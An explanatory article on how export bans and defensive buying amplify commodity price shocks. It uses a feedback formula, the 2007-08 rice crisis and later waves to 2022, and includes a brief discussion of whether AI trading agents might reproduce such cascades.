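# Shock amplification among automated agents in global commodity trade

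## How separate defensive moves add up to a larger shock

Shock amplification in commodity trade occurs when governments and firms, each protecting itself against a shortage, drive the world price higher than the shortage alone would have. Economists have studied it mostly in staple foods, where exporting countries tend to hold grain back when prices jump and importing countries buy ahead. The subject has widened since researchers began giving software agents ordering, trading and bargaining tasks, because agents acting for separate owners could come to make the same defensive moves.

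In a typical episode, a July drought ruins part of a large exporter's wheat crop. The world price rises, bread gets more expensive in the exporter's cities, and in August its government bans wheat exports. An importer that usually buys in October sees the price rising and one supplier gone, so it immediately orders more than it needs, which pushes the price up again. Foreign buyers then outbid local millers in a second exporting country, whose harvest was normal, and that country bans exports too.

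Russia banned wheat exports in mid-August 2010 after a drought. *Investigating Wheat Price with a Multi-Agent Model* (2018) simulated the market with and without the ban, and estimated that the price without it would have been 3.55% lower than the observed price. The effect of that single ban was modest, but effects are larger when many governments act, as they did between January 2008 and December 2010, when exporters imposed 85 new restrictions on food, according to the economics site VoxEU. Pascal Lamy, then head of the World Trade Organization (WTO), spoke of a "domino, market-closing, effect".

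Here, a *shock* is a sudden loss of supply or jump in demand that starts outside the system under study, like the drought. An *export restriction* is any ban, quota, tax, licence or minimum price that limits exports. It is one form of *insulation*, meaning policy that keeps a change in the world price from reaching domestic consumers. Importers can also insulate, by cutting a tariff or subsidising imports. A *cascade* is a chain of defensive moves in which the effects of earlier moves prompt later ones, so it includes the second exporter's ban but not the drought. A cascade does not have to spread through prices. In the trade model of *International crop trade networks* (2019), a country that receives too little grain cuts its own exports, its customers do the same, and the cascade stops only at countries that cannot cover their deficit by cutting exports further.

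An *AI agent* is a system built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, that observes a situation and takes actions, such as placing orders, for a *principal*. The principal is the person, firm or government whose interests the agent has instructions to serve.

### The feedback formula

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. It follows Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, in simplified form. Suppose the world loses a share s of its supply of some grain. When the price rises, consumers use less and producers sell more. Let ε stand for the two responses together: the percentage of world supply that a 1% price rise frees up. The price has to rise until the freed grain fills the gap, which means that

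price rise = s/ε

Now let countries that make up a share w of the market keep a fraction γ of the rise from their consumers. With a border measure such as an export tax, their farmers see the muted price too. Everyone in those countries responds to only 1 − γ of the rise, while the rest of the world responds to all of it. If the world price goes up by π, the grain freed is ε × π × [(1 − w) + w(1 − γ)], or more simply ε × π × (1 − wγ). This still has to equal s, and so

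π = (s/ε)/(1 − wγ)

The product wγ is the *feedback gain*, g: the share of a price rise that defensive responses add back in the next round.

With a shortfall of 2% and an ε of 0.2, the price rises 10% if no country insulates its market. Now suppose countries with 60% of the market keep three quarters of the rise out of their domestic markets, so that g = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. After the first 10% rise, their consumers use more and their farmers produce less than they would have without insulation, by a combined 0.9% of world supply. Others have to make up the difference, which takes a further price rise of 4.5%. Insulation against this second rise adds about 2% more, the next round adds 0.9%, and the whole series sums to 10/0.55, or about 18%.

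The same arithmetic covers other groups of countries, all with γ = 0.75:

| Who insulates | g | World price | Domestic price where governments insulate | Domestic price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | +10% | none | +10% |
| One country with 2% of the market | 0.015 | +10.2% | +2.5% | +10.2% |
| Countries with 60% of the market | 0.45 | +18.2% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| All but one country with 2% | 0.735 | +37.7% | +9.4% | +37.7% |
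| Everybody | 0.75 | +40% | +10% | none |

When everybody insulates, the world price rises 40% and domestic prices still rise 10%, the same as with no policy. Trade policy cannot produce the missing grain, so the world has to use less or grow more, and it does so only if the price people face rises 10% on average. That average is the same in every row. For instance, when 60% of the market insulates, prices rise 4.5% for that 60% and 18.2% for the other 40%.

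This assumes that supply and demand respond equally to price in every country. Martin and Anderson make a similar assumption about demand when they estimate the effect of actual policies, and they set farmers' short-run response to zero. Where countries differ, w has to be their share of the world's response to price rather than their share of the market. If the countries that insulate made up 60% of the market but 80% of that response, g would be 0.6 and the price would rise 25% instead of 18%. The assumption doesn't matter if every country insulates to the same degree. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, because large ones interact and don't simply add up.

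Early buying by importers, as in the opening example, requires a separate term. Suppose that for each 1% rise in the price, importers add 0.02% of world supply to their stocks. That extra demand raises the price by another 0.1%, so g increases by 0.1. In the case of the 60% group, g becomes 0.55 and the total price rise is 22%.

How large g can get depends mainly on how many governments join in. Martin and Anderson calculated that a shock has twice its normal effect on the world price if every country lets through half of the change, and 6.7 times if every country lets through 15%, the figure implied by a safeguard duty then under discussion at the WTO. Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, derived a multiplier of the same form, 1/(1 − η), for a world in which all exporters insulate fully and importers do nothing. Their η is the exporters' share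 of the world's response to price, which equals g with γ set to 1. If importers also insulate fully, the multiplier is infinite, and no price can balance the market because nobody has a reason to use less. Real policy has stayed well short of that. *Trade policy and food price volatility*, from the Food Security Portal, estimates that insulation has roughly doubled the effect of shocks on wheat and rice prices over some seventy years, which corresponds to a g of about 0.5.

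### Why each country insulates anyway

If no other country insulates, the country with 2% of the market can cut the price rise its consumers face from 10% to 2.5% by insulating, and the world price hardly moves. If every other country insulates, it has even more reason to do the same, because its consumers would face a rise of 37.7% if it stayed out and 10% if it joined. Whatever the others do, insulating makes food cheaper at home, and other countries bear almost all of the added cost. Martin and Anderson compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody gets a better view but anyone who stays seated gets a worse one.

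An importing country that limits the rise in consumer prices to 10% while the world price rises 40% must still pay its suppliers the full 40% increase. Its treasury covers the difference through subsidies or lost tariff revenue. Exporting countries receive that money as tax or as profit for holders of export licences, though their farmers get only the lower domestic price. General insulation therefore leaves consumers no better off than under free trade and moves income from importing countries to exporting ones.

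Giordani and colleagues explain the willingness to pay by loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. In their model, a government leaves trade alone while the world price stays within a normal range. Once the price passes a threshold, the government offsets all of the rise above it. At still higher prices it offsets only part, because the cost to the rest of the economy keeps growing. As a result, g can be zero for years and then jump when a shock pushes the price past the threshold, so behaviour in calm markets is a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis. The same logic holds for countries big enough to move the price themselves, and each large exporter's tax gives the other governments more reason to restrict.

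The gain from acting alone is less certain than it appears in the table. Martin, Mamun and Minot (2024), in *Food Trade Policy and Food Price Volatility*, used long series of rice and wheat prices to separate policy responses to the world price from erratic policy changes. Behind a closed border, news of a poor harvest makes the domestic price jump. Governments that set prices by decree often leave them unchanged for too long and then change them sharply; Food Security Portal cites a quadrupling of wheat prices in Egypt. Martin and colleagues found that in most countries these domestic disturbances, together with the more volatile world price, outweigh the stabilising effect of insulation. However, their result concerns volatility over decades, and a minister worried about the price of bread this month may still judge, correctly, that a ban will hold it down for now.

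### Comparing people with AI agents

If AI agents took over some of these decisions, the cascade could grow or shrink, depending on how g changed. AI agents *reproduce* a cascade if g is at least as high with them as with human decision makers, and they *dampen* it if g is lower. Raising g affects the price more than lowering it by the same amount. Starting from a g of 0.45 and a price rise of 18%, lowering g to 0.30 would reduce the rise to 14%, while raising g to 0.60 would increase it to 25%.

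Measuring this amplification directly would require AI agents that set trade policy in a real shortage. The available evidence comes from past food crises, simulated markets and supply-chain games, which partly resemble that situation. Five properties help to tell how far a result carries over: how strongly actors respond, how long the delays are, how correlated the actors' behaviour is, what each actor sees, and whose costs each actor counts.

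Strength is the property that enters the formula directly, through γ and the amount that importers buy ahead. Martin and colleagues measure it with a price-transmission coefficient, the fraction of a change in the world price that a government lets through in the short run. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives γ.

The formula compares the market before the shock with the market after all responses are complete, so it does not account for delay. Delay still affects prices in the meantime. *Understanding food inflation in India* (2017) describes how late policy announcements led state agencies to import at much higher prices, because the world market had by then priced in India's shortage. Faster decisions would avoid such losses, but they would also compress the cascade into a shorter period, before farmers could plant more, and a shortage raises prices more when supply has had no time to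 respond.

Correlated behaviour means that separate actors tend to make the same move, or the same mistake, at the same time. Martin and colleagues point out that countries' responses to the world price are likely to coincide and so magnify a shock, whereas errors specific to one government largely cancel out, like the risks of individual shares in a broad portfolio. Suppose that twenty countries of equal size each over- or underreact, typically by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the world's average error is typically about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 20). If all twenty make the same error, the average is typically the full 10. Governments that took advice from the same AI model might share its errors.

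Whether an actor can tell a real shortage from other people's reactions to one depends on what it can see. The second exporter in the opening example saw a rising price, which looks the same whether a drought or a foreign ban caused it. Giordani and colleagues note that after the first round governments are reacting only to each other's measures. Supply chains have a similar problem. In the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four players pass orders from shop to factory, only the shop sees what customers want, and orders swing more widely the closer they get to the factory (the bullwhip effect). Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*.

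The players of that game all try to minimize cost for the whole chain, whereas governments in a food crisis have no such shared goal. An official or AI agent working for one importer has no instruction to consider the cost to another. The game is therefore a limited guide to export bans. A decision maker responsible for all countries would have little reason to insulate any country's prices, except to shift the burden from poor consumers to richer ones, because the average price rise stays at 10% whatever anyone does.

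### Where automated agents already act

LLMs still do mostly narrow jobs in purchasing. Long and colleagues list demand forecasts and restocking decisions as typical, and describe a supply chain run entirely by cooperating agents as a more ambitious vision. Commodity merchants are at a similar stage. Firms in Asia have taken AI beyond pilot projects in trading and logistics, according to speakers in S&P Global's *Asian commodity firms accelerate AI adoption amid challenges* (2025). The chief innovation officer of the grain merchant Louis Dreyfus Company said the firm was working out what junior traders need to learn before they get tools that make automatic recommendations. Consultancies describe similarly limited roles for AI. Deloitte's *Unlock the AI advantage in commodity trading* recommends a pattern that begins "AI suggests, humans decide", and BCG describes agents handling parts of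 the middle and back office, where staff check and process trades that others have made.

McKinsey's *How agility and AI could rewire agriculture trading* (2026) reports that around one in three agricultural traders deploy AI, and that more than 60% of traders and processors are planning or piloting large projects. Most of those who deploy it struggle to get a material return. Consultancies sell such projects, so their adoption figures may be too high, and "AI" in these surveys covers much more than agents that act on their own.

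Futures markets, which trade contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a set price on a later date, were automated long before LLMs arrived. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, studied 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018 (CFTC (2019) announced the results). Gizmodo reported that at least 70% of trades in grains and oilseeds were automated, as in every other group of markets studied except livestock. McKinsey sees algorithms placing a growing share of volume in agricultural markets, and warns that badly calibrated risk agents could trigger a run of automatic stop-loss orders, in which each large player's forced sale sets off the next.

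Traders in finance generally think LLM agents that trade on their own for a principal are "a long way off" because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. The CFTC has nonetheless started to prepare for them. It put the question of whether its rules cover trades by autonomous agents on the agenda of a forum on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Its chairman, Michael Selig, also asked the industry for its views on AI in derivatives, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

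Officials have begun to use AI to supervise markets. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission is building systems for this purpose. But ministers and their staff still handle export bans, and no government appears to have said publicly that it took an AI agent's advice on one.

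## Rice in 2007 and 2008

In October 2007 a tonne of Thai 100% B, the high grade of white rice that traders use as a benchmark, cost $335. By late April 2008 it cost more than $1,000. David Dawe and Tom Slayton write in Prakash (2011), *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets*, that the price had never before doubled within six months, even in the food crisis of 1973–74. Wheat and maize had become expensive earlier, partly because of bad weather and demand for biofuel, but the world's rice harvests were good throughout. The episode therefore comes close to isolating the effect of defensive moves on a price.

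World production of unhusked rice rose 1.1%, from 635.2 million tonnes in 2005/06 to 642.1 million in 2006/07, about as fast as Asia's population grew. It rose by 2.9% and 4.1% in the next two years. Stocks stood at 18% of annual use in each of the three years before the crisis. They had fallen from 37% in 2000/01, but nearly all of the decline took place in China, which ran down enormous reserves without changing its foreign trade much. In the first four months of 2008, while the price more than doubled, countries traded 20% more rice than a year earlier.

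The international rice market was vulnerable because it was small relative to production. Only about 7% of the world's rice crosses a border, compared with 13% of maize and 20% of wheat, and governments do much of the buying and selling. India's exports fell by 3.2 million tonnes in 2008, which was less than 1% of world production but a tenth of world trade.

### From India's ban to the peak

India was the first to restrict rice exports, because of problems with its wheat supply. Weather had damaged the 2006 wheat crop, and the country had to import 6.7 million tonnes, the most in over thirty years, which the opposition turned into a scandal. State elections were close, and a national election would follow. By 2007 imported wheat cost more than Indian exporters were getting for their rice. Keeping rice at home would let the government import less wheat and still have the same amount of grain.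 On 9 October it banned exports of all rice except basmati, an expensive aromatic type. Three weeks later it replaced the ban with a minimum export price of $425 a tonne, about $100 above competing rice from Pakistan. It raised the minimum several times, to $1,000 by late March, and returned to a full ban on 1 April.

Foreign buyers could not tell how long this would last or how much rice India would still export. According to *Rice Crisis Forensics* (Slayton, 2009), a detailed chronology, traders expected to lose 3.5 to 4 million tonnes. In fact, more than 2.5 million tonnes left India in the six months after October, some of it probably on false invoices. By February the Thai price had reached $481.

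Vietnam usually stops taking export orders in late summer and starts again when it can see how large the winter-spring crop will be, so nobody worried when it stopped in July 2007. It resumed on 18 January 2008 and stopped again on 5 February. A cold spell had destroyed seedlings in the north, inflation was high, and the state trading company Vinafood 2 had sold the Philippines rice that it had not yet bought. A ban kept other exporters from bidding against Vinafood 2 for supplies. The cold only delayed the northern harvest, and the southern crop set a record, but officials did not know that in February. They extended the ban to April and then through June.

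The Philippines was the world's largest rice importer. Its National Food Authority had ordered about 622,000 tonnes from Vietnam for the first quarter, but only about 321,000 arrived. By early February the agency had enough rice for eight days, roughly half its target. President Arroyo was unpopular and had involved herself personally in managing the rice supply. One official told Slayton that the government also planned to import more than it needed in 2008, so that it could import very little in the year before the presidential election and call that a success.

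All this explains why the agency bought early and in bulk, but not the prices it accepted. Forecasters expected a record dry-season harvest, and private traders, who held most of the country's rice, were well stocked. The table uses Slayton's figures for a cheaper grade with 25% broken grains.

| Purchase | Tonnes sought | Tonnes bought, all grades and origins | Vietnamese rice, delivered to the Philippines | Same grade inside Vietnam |
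|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2007 | 500,000 | 423,000 | $410 | $328 |
| 29 January 2008 | 550,000 | 464,000 | $481 | $346 |
| 11 March | 550,000 | 387,000 | $716 | $408 |
| 17 April | 500,000 | 364,000 | $1,200 | $447 |
| 5 May | 675,000 | none | no sale | $513 |
| Mid-June | 600,000 | 600,000 | $935 (estimate) | $476 |

The gap between the two prices was $82 in December, about what it cost to load, ship and finance the rice. By April it was $753. The agency bought in single large auctions on terms that favoured Vinafood 2, and in March it accepted every offer, although they were about $150 above the market price. Nine days before the April auction, the president announced another for May, so sellers knew the buyer would soon be back and had good reason to offer little rice at high prices.

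News of the April price set off a rush to buy rice in Vietnam. Merchants who normally dealt in other goods bought it, and the price in Ho Chi Minh City doubled within two days. Shoppers in Hong Kong had already emptied the shelves in late March, and some American stores limited rice sales in April. In the Philippines, police raided warehouses in search of speculators. Mill owners there, who risked life imprisonment for hoarding, reportedly shut their mills because they might be arrested even for holding normal stocks.

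Nobody knows how much private hoarding added to the price of rice. Statistics on stocks are annual and unreliable, and they don't include what households store. Dawe and Slayton cite work by the economist Peter Timmer showing that small extra purchases by millions of families can add up to a large amount.

Egypt and Cambodia also banned exports. China held large stocks but shipped only 56,000 tonnes between April and June, a third of the amount a year earlier. Malaysia announced that it would increase its reserve from 92,000 to 550,000 tonnes, and Nigeria announced that it would import an extra 500,000 tonnes. Neither country carried out its plan, but buyers and sellers could not know that at the time. They also heard that Brazil had banned exports, but it had only held back government stocks.

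Thailand, the largest exporter, never restricted sales. It shipped 11.7 million tonnes in the year to September 2008, 3.1 million more than its 2002–06 average. The increase nearly matched the loss from India. But the Thai government kept 2.1 million tonnes in its own stocks. In late March the commerce minister urged farmers not to sell yet, saying the price would reach $1,000 by June. A month later the prime minister revived a plan for a cartel of rice exporters, but dropped it within a week after protests from abroad.

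The sources differ on the peak price. Slayton puts it at more than $1,200 in late April and early May, whereas the chapter in Prakash, which uses weekly data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives just over $1,000 in the second half of May. Adjusted for inflation, even that was lower than the price in 74 of the 82 years from 1900 to 1981.

### How the price came down

Japan held 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice that it didn't want. KUNC's *How Fear Drove World Rice Markets Insane* (2011) explains that WTO commitments had obliged Japan to buy the rice from the United States, and that it could not re-export it without American consent. Slayton and Timmer started a campaign to get the rice released. On 9 May 2008 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, published their argument that the price could fall to between $500 and $600 by the end of June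 if Japan, Thailand and China sold their existing stocks. Within days the US government indicated that it would not object to Japan re-exporting the rice. Thai rice futures fell 29% between 13 May and 3 June.

On 2 June 2008, Japan pledged to release more than 300,000 tonnes of rice, but it did not do so. Its rice exports for the whole year were less than 117,000 tonnes, below the 2007 total. Expectations of a smaller supply had raised the price, and the prospect of more rice was enough to lower it.

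This account comes mainly from the two men who proposed the plan, and other events happened in the same weeks. The Philippine auction of 5 May failed because Vinafood 2 was the only bidder and had not supplied the required state guarantee. The largest buyer then withdrew and said it would not pay more than $1,200 again. Pakistan confirmed that it had another million tonnes to sell. In June the Philippines bought directly from Vietnam at a lower price, and Vietnam lifted its ban.

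It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but all of them changed what people expected. They outweighed the news of a cyclone in Myanmar's main rice region on 3 May and an earthquake in Sichuan on 12 May. The later fall, to $515 by mid-December, had broader causes. Farmers had planted more, the financial crisis made credit scarce, freight rates collapsed, and wheat and maize prices also fell by about half.

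### How much trade policy added

Martin and Anderson estimated how much of the price rise came from policy by comparing prices inside each country with the world price. T is the domestic price divided by the world price. A tariff of 20% gives a T of 1.2, and an export tax pushes T below 1. When the world price jumps and a government restricts exports or cuts a tariff, its country's T falls. If farmers don't respond to prices in the short run and consumers in every country respond equally, the average fall in T, weighted by consumption, is approximately what policy added to the world price.

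For rice, average T fell from 1.33 in 2005 to 0.72 in 2008, or 46%, while the world price rose 127%. Their published shares fit the following arithmetic. A rise of 127% multiplies the price by 2.27, and

2.27 ≈ 1.46 × 1.55

Policy therefore raised the price by 46% and everything else raised it by 55%, so policy's share is 46/(46 + 55), or 45%. For wheat, T fell 28% and the price rose 114%. Since 2.14 ≈ 1.28 × 1.67, policy's share is 28/(28 + 67), or 29%. In the feedback formula, these shares correspond to a g of roughly 0.45 for rice and 0.3 for wheat.

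The estimate has a wide margin of error in both directions. It treats a 46% fall in T as a 46% increase in the world price, an approximation that works for small changes but understates large ones. If T falls to 54% of its old level and domestic prices don't move, the world price must rise to 1/0.54, or 1.85, times its old level. By this calculation, policy raised the price by 85%, which leaves only 23% for all other causes.

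However, T also falls when local prices are slow to follow the world market, even without any government decision. Martin and Anderson warn that their figures for developing countries after 2004 are less reliable than the earlier ones because the price data are cruder and some countries are missing. Annual averages also blur a spike that lasted a few months.

Governments had done the same thing between 1972 and 1974, when average T for rice fell even further, by 58%. Rich countries took part then but mostly did not in 2008. Their absence made little difference because they eat only about 3% of the world's rice.

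### Testing whether bans lead to more bans

Martin and Anderson infer policy from prices. Giordani, Rocha and Ruta (2012), in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Export Policy*, began with recorded export restrictions and their model of loss aversion. In it, a person's wellbeing is

U = c₀ + u(c) − h(Ū − c₀ − u(c))

Here c is the food a person consumes, c₀ everything else, and Ū the standard of living the person is used to. The penalty h applies only to people who fall below Ū. For workers, that happens when the domestic food price passes a threshold p̄. Landowners suffer when the price is too low, and for this reason the same government may subsidise exports in a glut. Governments in the model maximise the welfare of the whole population, penalties included. Just above the threshold, where governments offset the whole rise in the world price p*, the export tax is

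t = p* − p̄

Suppose two equal exporters both have a threshold of $350, importers leave their policies alone, and supply and demand respond equally to price. A tax of $1 in both countries then raises the world price by 50 cents. A poor harvest lifts the price to $400, and both governments set a tax of $50. This pushes the world price to $425, so both raise the tax to $75, which raises the price again. The increases continue until the tax reaches $100 and the world price reaches $450. The taxes therefore double the rise above the threshold, from the $50 caused by the harvest alone to $100.

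Giordani and colleagues tested whether a government becomes more likely to restrict trade in a product when other exporters have already done so, using monthly data on 125 countries and 29 food products from 2008 to 2010. Almost half of the 85 restrictions in the data were outright bans. Restrictions covered nearly 35% of world trade in rice and 14% in wheat. When the share of trade under restriction doubled, the probability of a new restriction rose by 2% on average and by 4% for staple foods. Once the calculation included this share, the world price mattered less and in some versions had no clear effect, as one would expect if governments were reacting to each other. Countries with more than a tenth of world exports in a product accounted for most of the effect.

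Such a correlation does not establish the direction of causation, because restrictions raise prices and high prices lead to restrictions. Giordani and colleagues therefore looked for outside events that affect one directly and the other only through it. For prices, they used rainfall in the five largest producing countries. For restrictions, they used approaching elections in those countries and restrictions on related products. Using rainfall and elections, they estimated both effects together and found that a 1% increase in the share of trade under restriction raised the world price by 1.1%. From this, they roughly estimated in VoxEU that food prices in 2008–10 would have been 13% lower on average without export restrictions.

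Both outside events used to isolate the effect of restrictions on prices are open to doubt. The first is elections, on the argument that governments listen more to farmers before a vote and farmers oppose export bans. The data fit this argument on average, but India did the reverse. The second is restrictions on related products. A jump in the oil price could lead governments to restrict several grains at once and also raise the price of each, which would leave the effect of the restrictions mixed with that of oil. In the later version of the study, Giordani and colleagues replaced restrictions on related products with the number of WTO complaints about food-safety rules for such products. They also added tariff cuts by importers, which brought the total to 281 measures. For staple foods, each additional percentage point of world trade under such measures raised the price by between 1.1%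 and 2.8% relative to its normal level.

The 13% is not directly comparable to Martin and Anderson's 45%, because it is a share of the price level and theirs is a share of the price rise. As a share of the price level, their result means that rice would have been almost a third cheaper without the policy changes. The 13% is also an average over many foods that governments hardly restricted. The data behind it begin in January 2008, three months after India's first ban, and one of the two sources, the WTO's monitoring reports, covers measures taken after the financial crisis later that year. The data therefore probably omit many of the steps that made rice so expensive.

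### Oil, biofuels, the dollar and speculation

Food prices rose in 2007 and 2008 for several reasons that had little to do with export bans. Oil rose from $61 a barrel in December 2006 to more than $145 in July 2008, the dollar was weak, biofuel programmes used up maize, and the 2006/07 world wheat crop was 4.7% smaller than the previous year's. Many people also blamed investors in futures markets.

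Most of these explanations fit rice badly. Rice is not a significant raw material for biofuel, and its futures markets are too small to have much influence on the world price. FAO concluded that some demand must have shifted to rice as other grains became more expensive, but that the price rose well beyond what this shift can explain. Maize prices had risen 54% in six months and wheat prices 125% in ten, whereas rice prices tripled in six.

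The timing also counts against oil as an explanation. More expensive fuel and fertiliser raise the cost of growing and shipping rice, but rice prices were already falling in late May, while oil peaked in July and the fertiliser urea in August. The weak dollar raised the dollar price of every commodity somewhat, so it cannot explain why rice rose so much more than the others.

Speculation contributed, as farmers, merchants and families hoarded physical rice. But they were reacting to bans and auctions that had already moved the price, so their hoarding was part of the cascade rather than a separate explanation for it. The other causes mattered most at the start. India banned rice exports because wheat was expensive, and general alarm about food and fuel made other governments quicker to act.

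### Who gained and who paid

There is a case for India's export ban. When India first banned exports, its retail rice prices were 9.6% higher than a year earlier, and by July 2008 they were 27% higher. In the Philippines, retail prices in June were 60% higher than a year earlier. Slayton argues that India caused most of its own increase by promising farmers 19% more for rice and almost 30% more for wheat. If so, little of the increase came from abroad, and the ban worked as intended. Poor Indians spend more than half their income on food, and Indian ministers were accountable to Indian voters, not to those in the Philippines or Senegal.

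Martin and Anderson's figures show who managed to stay out of the way. Multiplying the change in the world price by the change in T gives the approximate rise in domestic prices, in dollars, between 2005 and 2008:

| | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| World market | +127% | +114% |
| Average domestic price | +23% | +55% |
| Developing countries in Asia | +21% | +24% |
| Africa | +61% | +101% |
| Latin America | +29% | +76% |
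| High-income countries | +42% | +84% |

For wheat, insulation worked for the countries that used it. Prices rose less than half as much as the average in Asia, and nearly twice as much as the average in Africa. Martin and Anderson accept that the policy may have steadied prices in some regions by making them less steady in others. But Asia eats most of the world's rice, so it could hardly escape the average increase in rice prices. Prices there rose 21%, compared with an average of 23%. Some Asian countries did better than others, but the region gained very little from its restrictions.

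Vietnam's export ban failed even at home. Between late January and early May, the local price of rice rose from $346 to $513. Foreign demand then disappeared just before a record summer crop, and farmers who could have sold unhusked rice for $340 a tonne in May got less than $188 by the end of October. Exporting companies in the provinces were left with expensive stocks and paid nearly 20% interest on the loans that financed them.

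The Philippines spent about $390 million on its April purchase, more than twice what it spent in December, for less rice. Its subsidy to rice consumers rose from 12.4 billion pesos in 2007 to 31 billion ($695 million) in 2008, according to an Asian Development Bank estimate that Slayton cites. Bangladesh needed an extra million tonnes of imports after a cyclone in November 2007. India promised it 500,000 tonnes but delivered only 100,000 at the agreed price of $399 a tonne. It charged $430 a tonne for the rest and did not complete the shipments until December 2008.

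People rioted over food prices in Mauritania, Senegal, Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast and Haiti, where the prime minister lost his post. In Cameroon, 40 people died in riots over food, fuel and the president's attempt to stay in power. Most African and Latin American governments had closed their state food agencies in the 1980s and had few ways to keep world prices from raising domestic ones.

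## Food export restrictions from the 2010 wheat ban to 2026

No wave of food export restrictions since 2008 has tripled the price of a staple, although at least one involved more governments than the 2008 wave. The waves differ in reach and duration, so comparing them may show what stops them. In *Role of International Price and Domestic Inflation in Triggering Export Restrictions*, Mamun and Laborde (2024) counted the measures in four crises. They used a database that the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research centre in Washington, compiles from official and unofficial sources.

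| Crisis | Countries | Products | Measures | Average length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food prices, 2007–08 | 33 | 194 | 868 | 14.2 |
| Food prices, 2010–11 | 13 | 31 | 65 | 12.8 |
| Covid-19, 2020 | 23 | 151 | 329 | 1.9 |
| War in Ukraine, from 2022 | 38 | 83 | 329 | 14.9 |

The last column divides the total months in force by the number of measures. A measure here means one country restricting one product in one way, so a decree that covers twenty product codes counts as twenty measures. This helps explain why the database has 868 measures for 2007–08 alone, while Giordani and colleagues counted 85 restrictions between 2008 and 2010. The average for the war in Ukraine is too low because some measures were still in force when the data ended.

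Governments imposed as many export restrictions in response to the pandemic as to the war, but the pandemic restrictions typically lasted two months and the war restrictions fifteen. In 2010–11 few governments restricted exports, but those that did kept their restrictions almost as long as governments had in 2007–08.

### Russia's wheat ban of 2010

Drought and fires cut Russia's grain harvest by more than a third in 2010. On 5 August the government announced a ban on grain exports, which took effect ten days later. The ban was supposed to end in December, but the government extended it and did not reopen exports until 1 July 2011. Ukraine set export quotas in October 2010.

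American hard red winter wheat, a common benchmark, rose from less than $160 a tonne in June 2010 to about $270 in September and almost $350 the following February. If the simulation that put the price 3.55% lower without Russia's ban is roughly right, the ban accounts for little of this rise. The harvest failure reduced supply far more than the ban could, and bad weather later damaged crops in other exporting countries. Importers also bought ahead. Algeria, for example, bought more than a million tonnes in January 2011, after riots over food prices.

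The export restrictions did not spread far. The United States, the European Union and Australia kept exporting, and world wheat stocks were about 30% of annual use, compared with about 20% in 2008. *When Policy Responses Make Things Worse*, an earlier article on IFPRI's Food Security Portal, notes that exports of wheat, rice and palm oil fell much less in 2010–11 than in 2008 or 2022. Rice prices rose far less than wheat prices, even though India kept its 2008 ban on exports of ordinary rice until September 2011.

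### Two months of restrictions in 2020

Covid-19 led governments to restrict food exports before food had become scarce. Kazakhstan stopped exports of wheat flour and several other foods in late March 2020, and Vietnam suspended new rice export contracts in the same week. Russia set a grain quota for April to June. These governments feared closed borders, panic buying and interrupted deliveries.

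IFPRI tracks the weekly share of the world's food exports, measured in calories, that is under restriction. In 2020 this share began to rise quickly in week 11 (mid-March), peaked in week 20 and dropped sharply in week 27, at the start of July. World food prices moved in the opposite direction, falling sharply in week 21, when restrictions were near their peak, because demand was collapsing. In 2008 and 2022, by contrast, restrictions were widest when prices were high.

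Rice was the exception. The Thai price rose by about a quarter between February and April 2020, to roughly $560 a tonne, while Vietnam was restricting exports. Vietnam allowed 400,000 tonnes of exports in April and removed the limit in May, and the price fell back. World stocks of wheat and rice were each more than a third of annual use, about twice the share for rice in 2007.

These stocks probably helped the restrictions end quickly. Falling demand also removed the usual reason for keeping a restriction, and governments soon learned that ships were still sailing. One episode is not enough to establish which of these factors mattered most.

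### Palm oil and wheat in 2022

Russia and Ukraine together supplied about 12% of the calories traded worldwide when Russia invaded in February 2022. The war made their exports harder to ship, and other countries soon restricted their own exports. The World Bank's *How export restrictions are impacting global food prices* counted 34 countries with restrictions on food or fertilizer exports by 2 June. Two thirds of the 74 restrictive measures then active were complete bans.

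Indonesia, which supplies more than half of the world's palm oil exports, had started restricting them before Russia invaded Ukraine. In January 2022 it capped the price of cooking oil and required exporters to sell part of their output at home. Shops ran out of oil at the capped price. The government changed its rules several times, then banned palm oil exports altogether on 28 April.

The ban lasted less than four weeks. Indonesia produces much more palm oil than it uses, so storage tanks filled up, mills stopped buying fruit, and farmers protested because their income had collapsed. Exports resumed on 23 May. Indonesia later cut its export charges to clear the surplus, and the world price fell from above $1,700 a tonne in the spring to below $1,000 by September.

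India's ban on wheat exports started two weeks after Indonesia's palm oil ban and lasted more than four years. A heatwave in March had damaged the crop just as the government was encouraging traders to replace Ukrainian wheat on the world market. On 13 May the government banned exports. Although India was a minor wheat exporter, wheat futures in Chicago rose on the next trading day by the exchange's daily limit. More generally, a study by Adjemian, Petrott and Robe, which Mamun and Laborde summarise, found that the volatility implied by wheat and maize option prices rises on the day of an export ban and in the days after it.

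The price of hard red winter wheat peaked at about $520 a tonne in May 2022, the month India banned wheat exports. That was a third higher than in February. The price was back to its February level by July, when Russia and Ukraine agreed to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. India kept the ban in force long after the price rise that had prompted it.

Storage and domestic demand explain much of the contrast between the two bans. Indonesia had nowhere to store its surplus palm oil and no use for it at home, so its own producers bore the cost within days. India could eat or store its wheat, and the government wanted to rebuild its reserves.

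### Estimates of the price effects

The World Bank estimated how much export bans added to world prices between January and June 2022. These are the products for which it found an increase of more than 5%:

| Product | Price increase from bans | Largest exporter with a ban, and its share of world exports |
|---|---|---|
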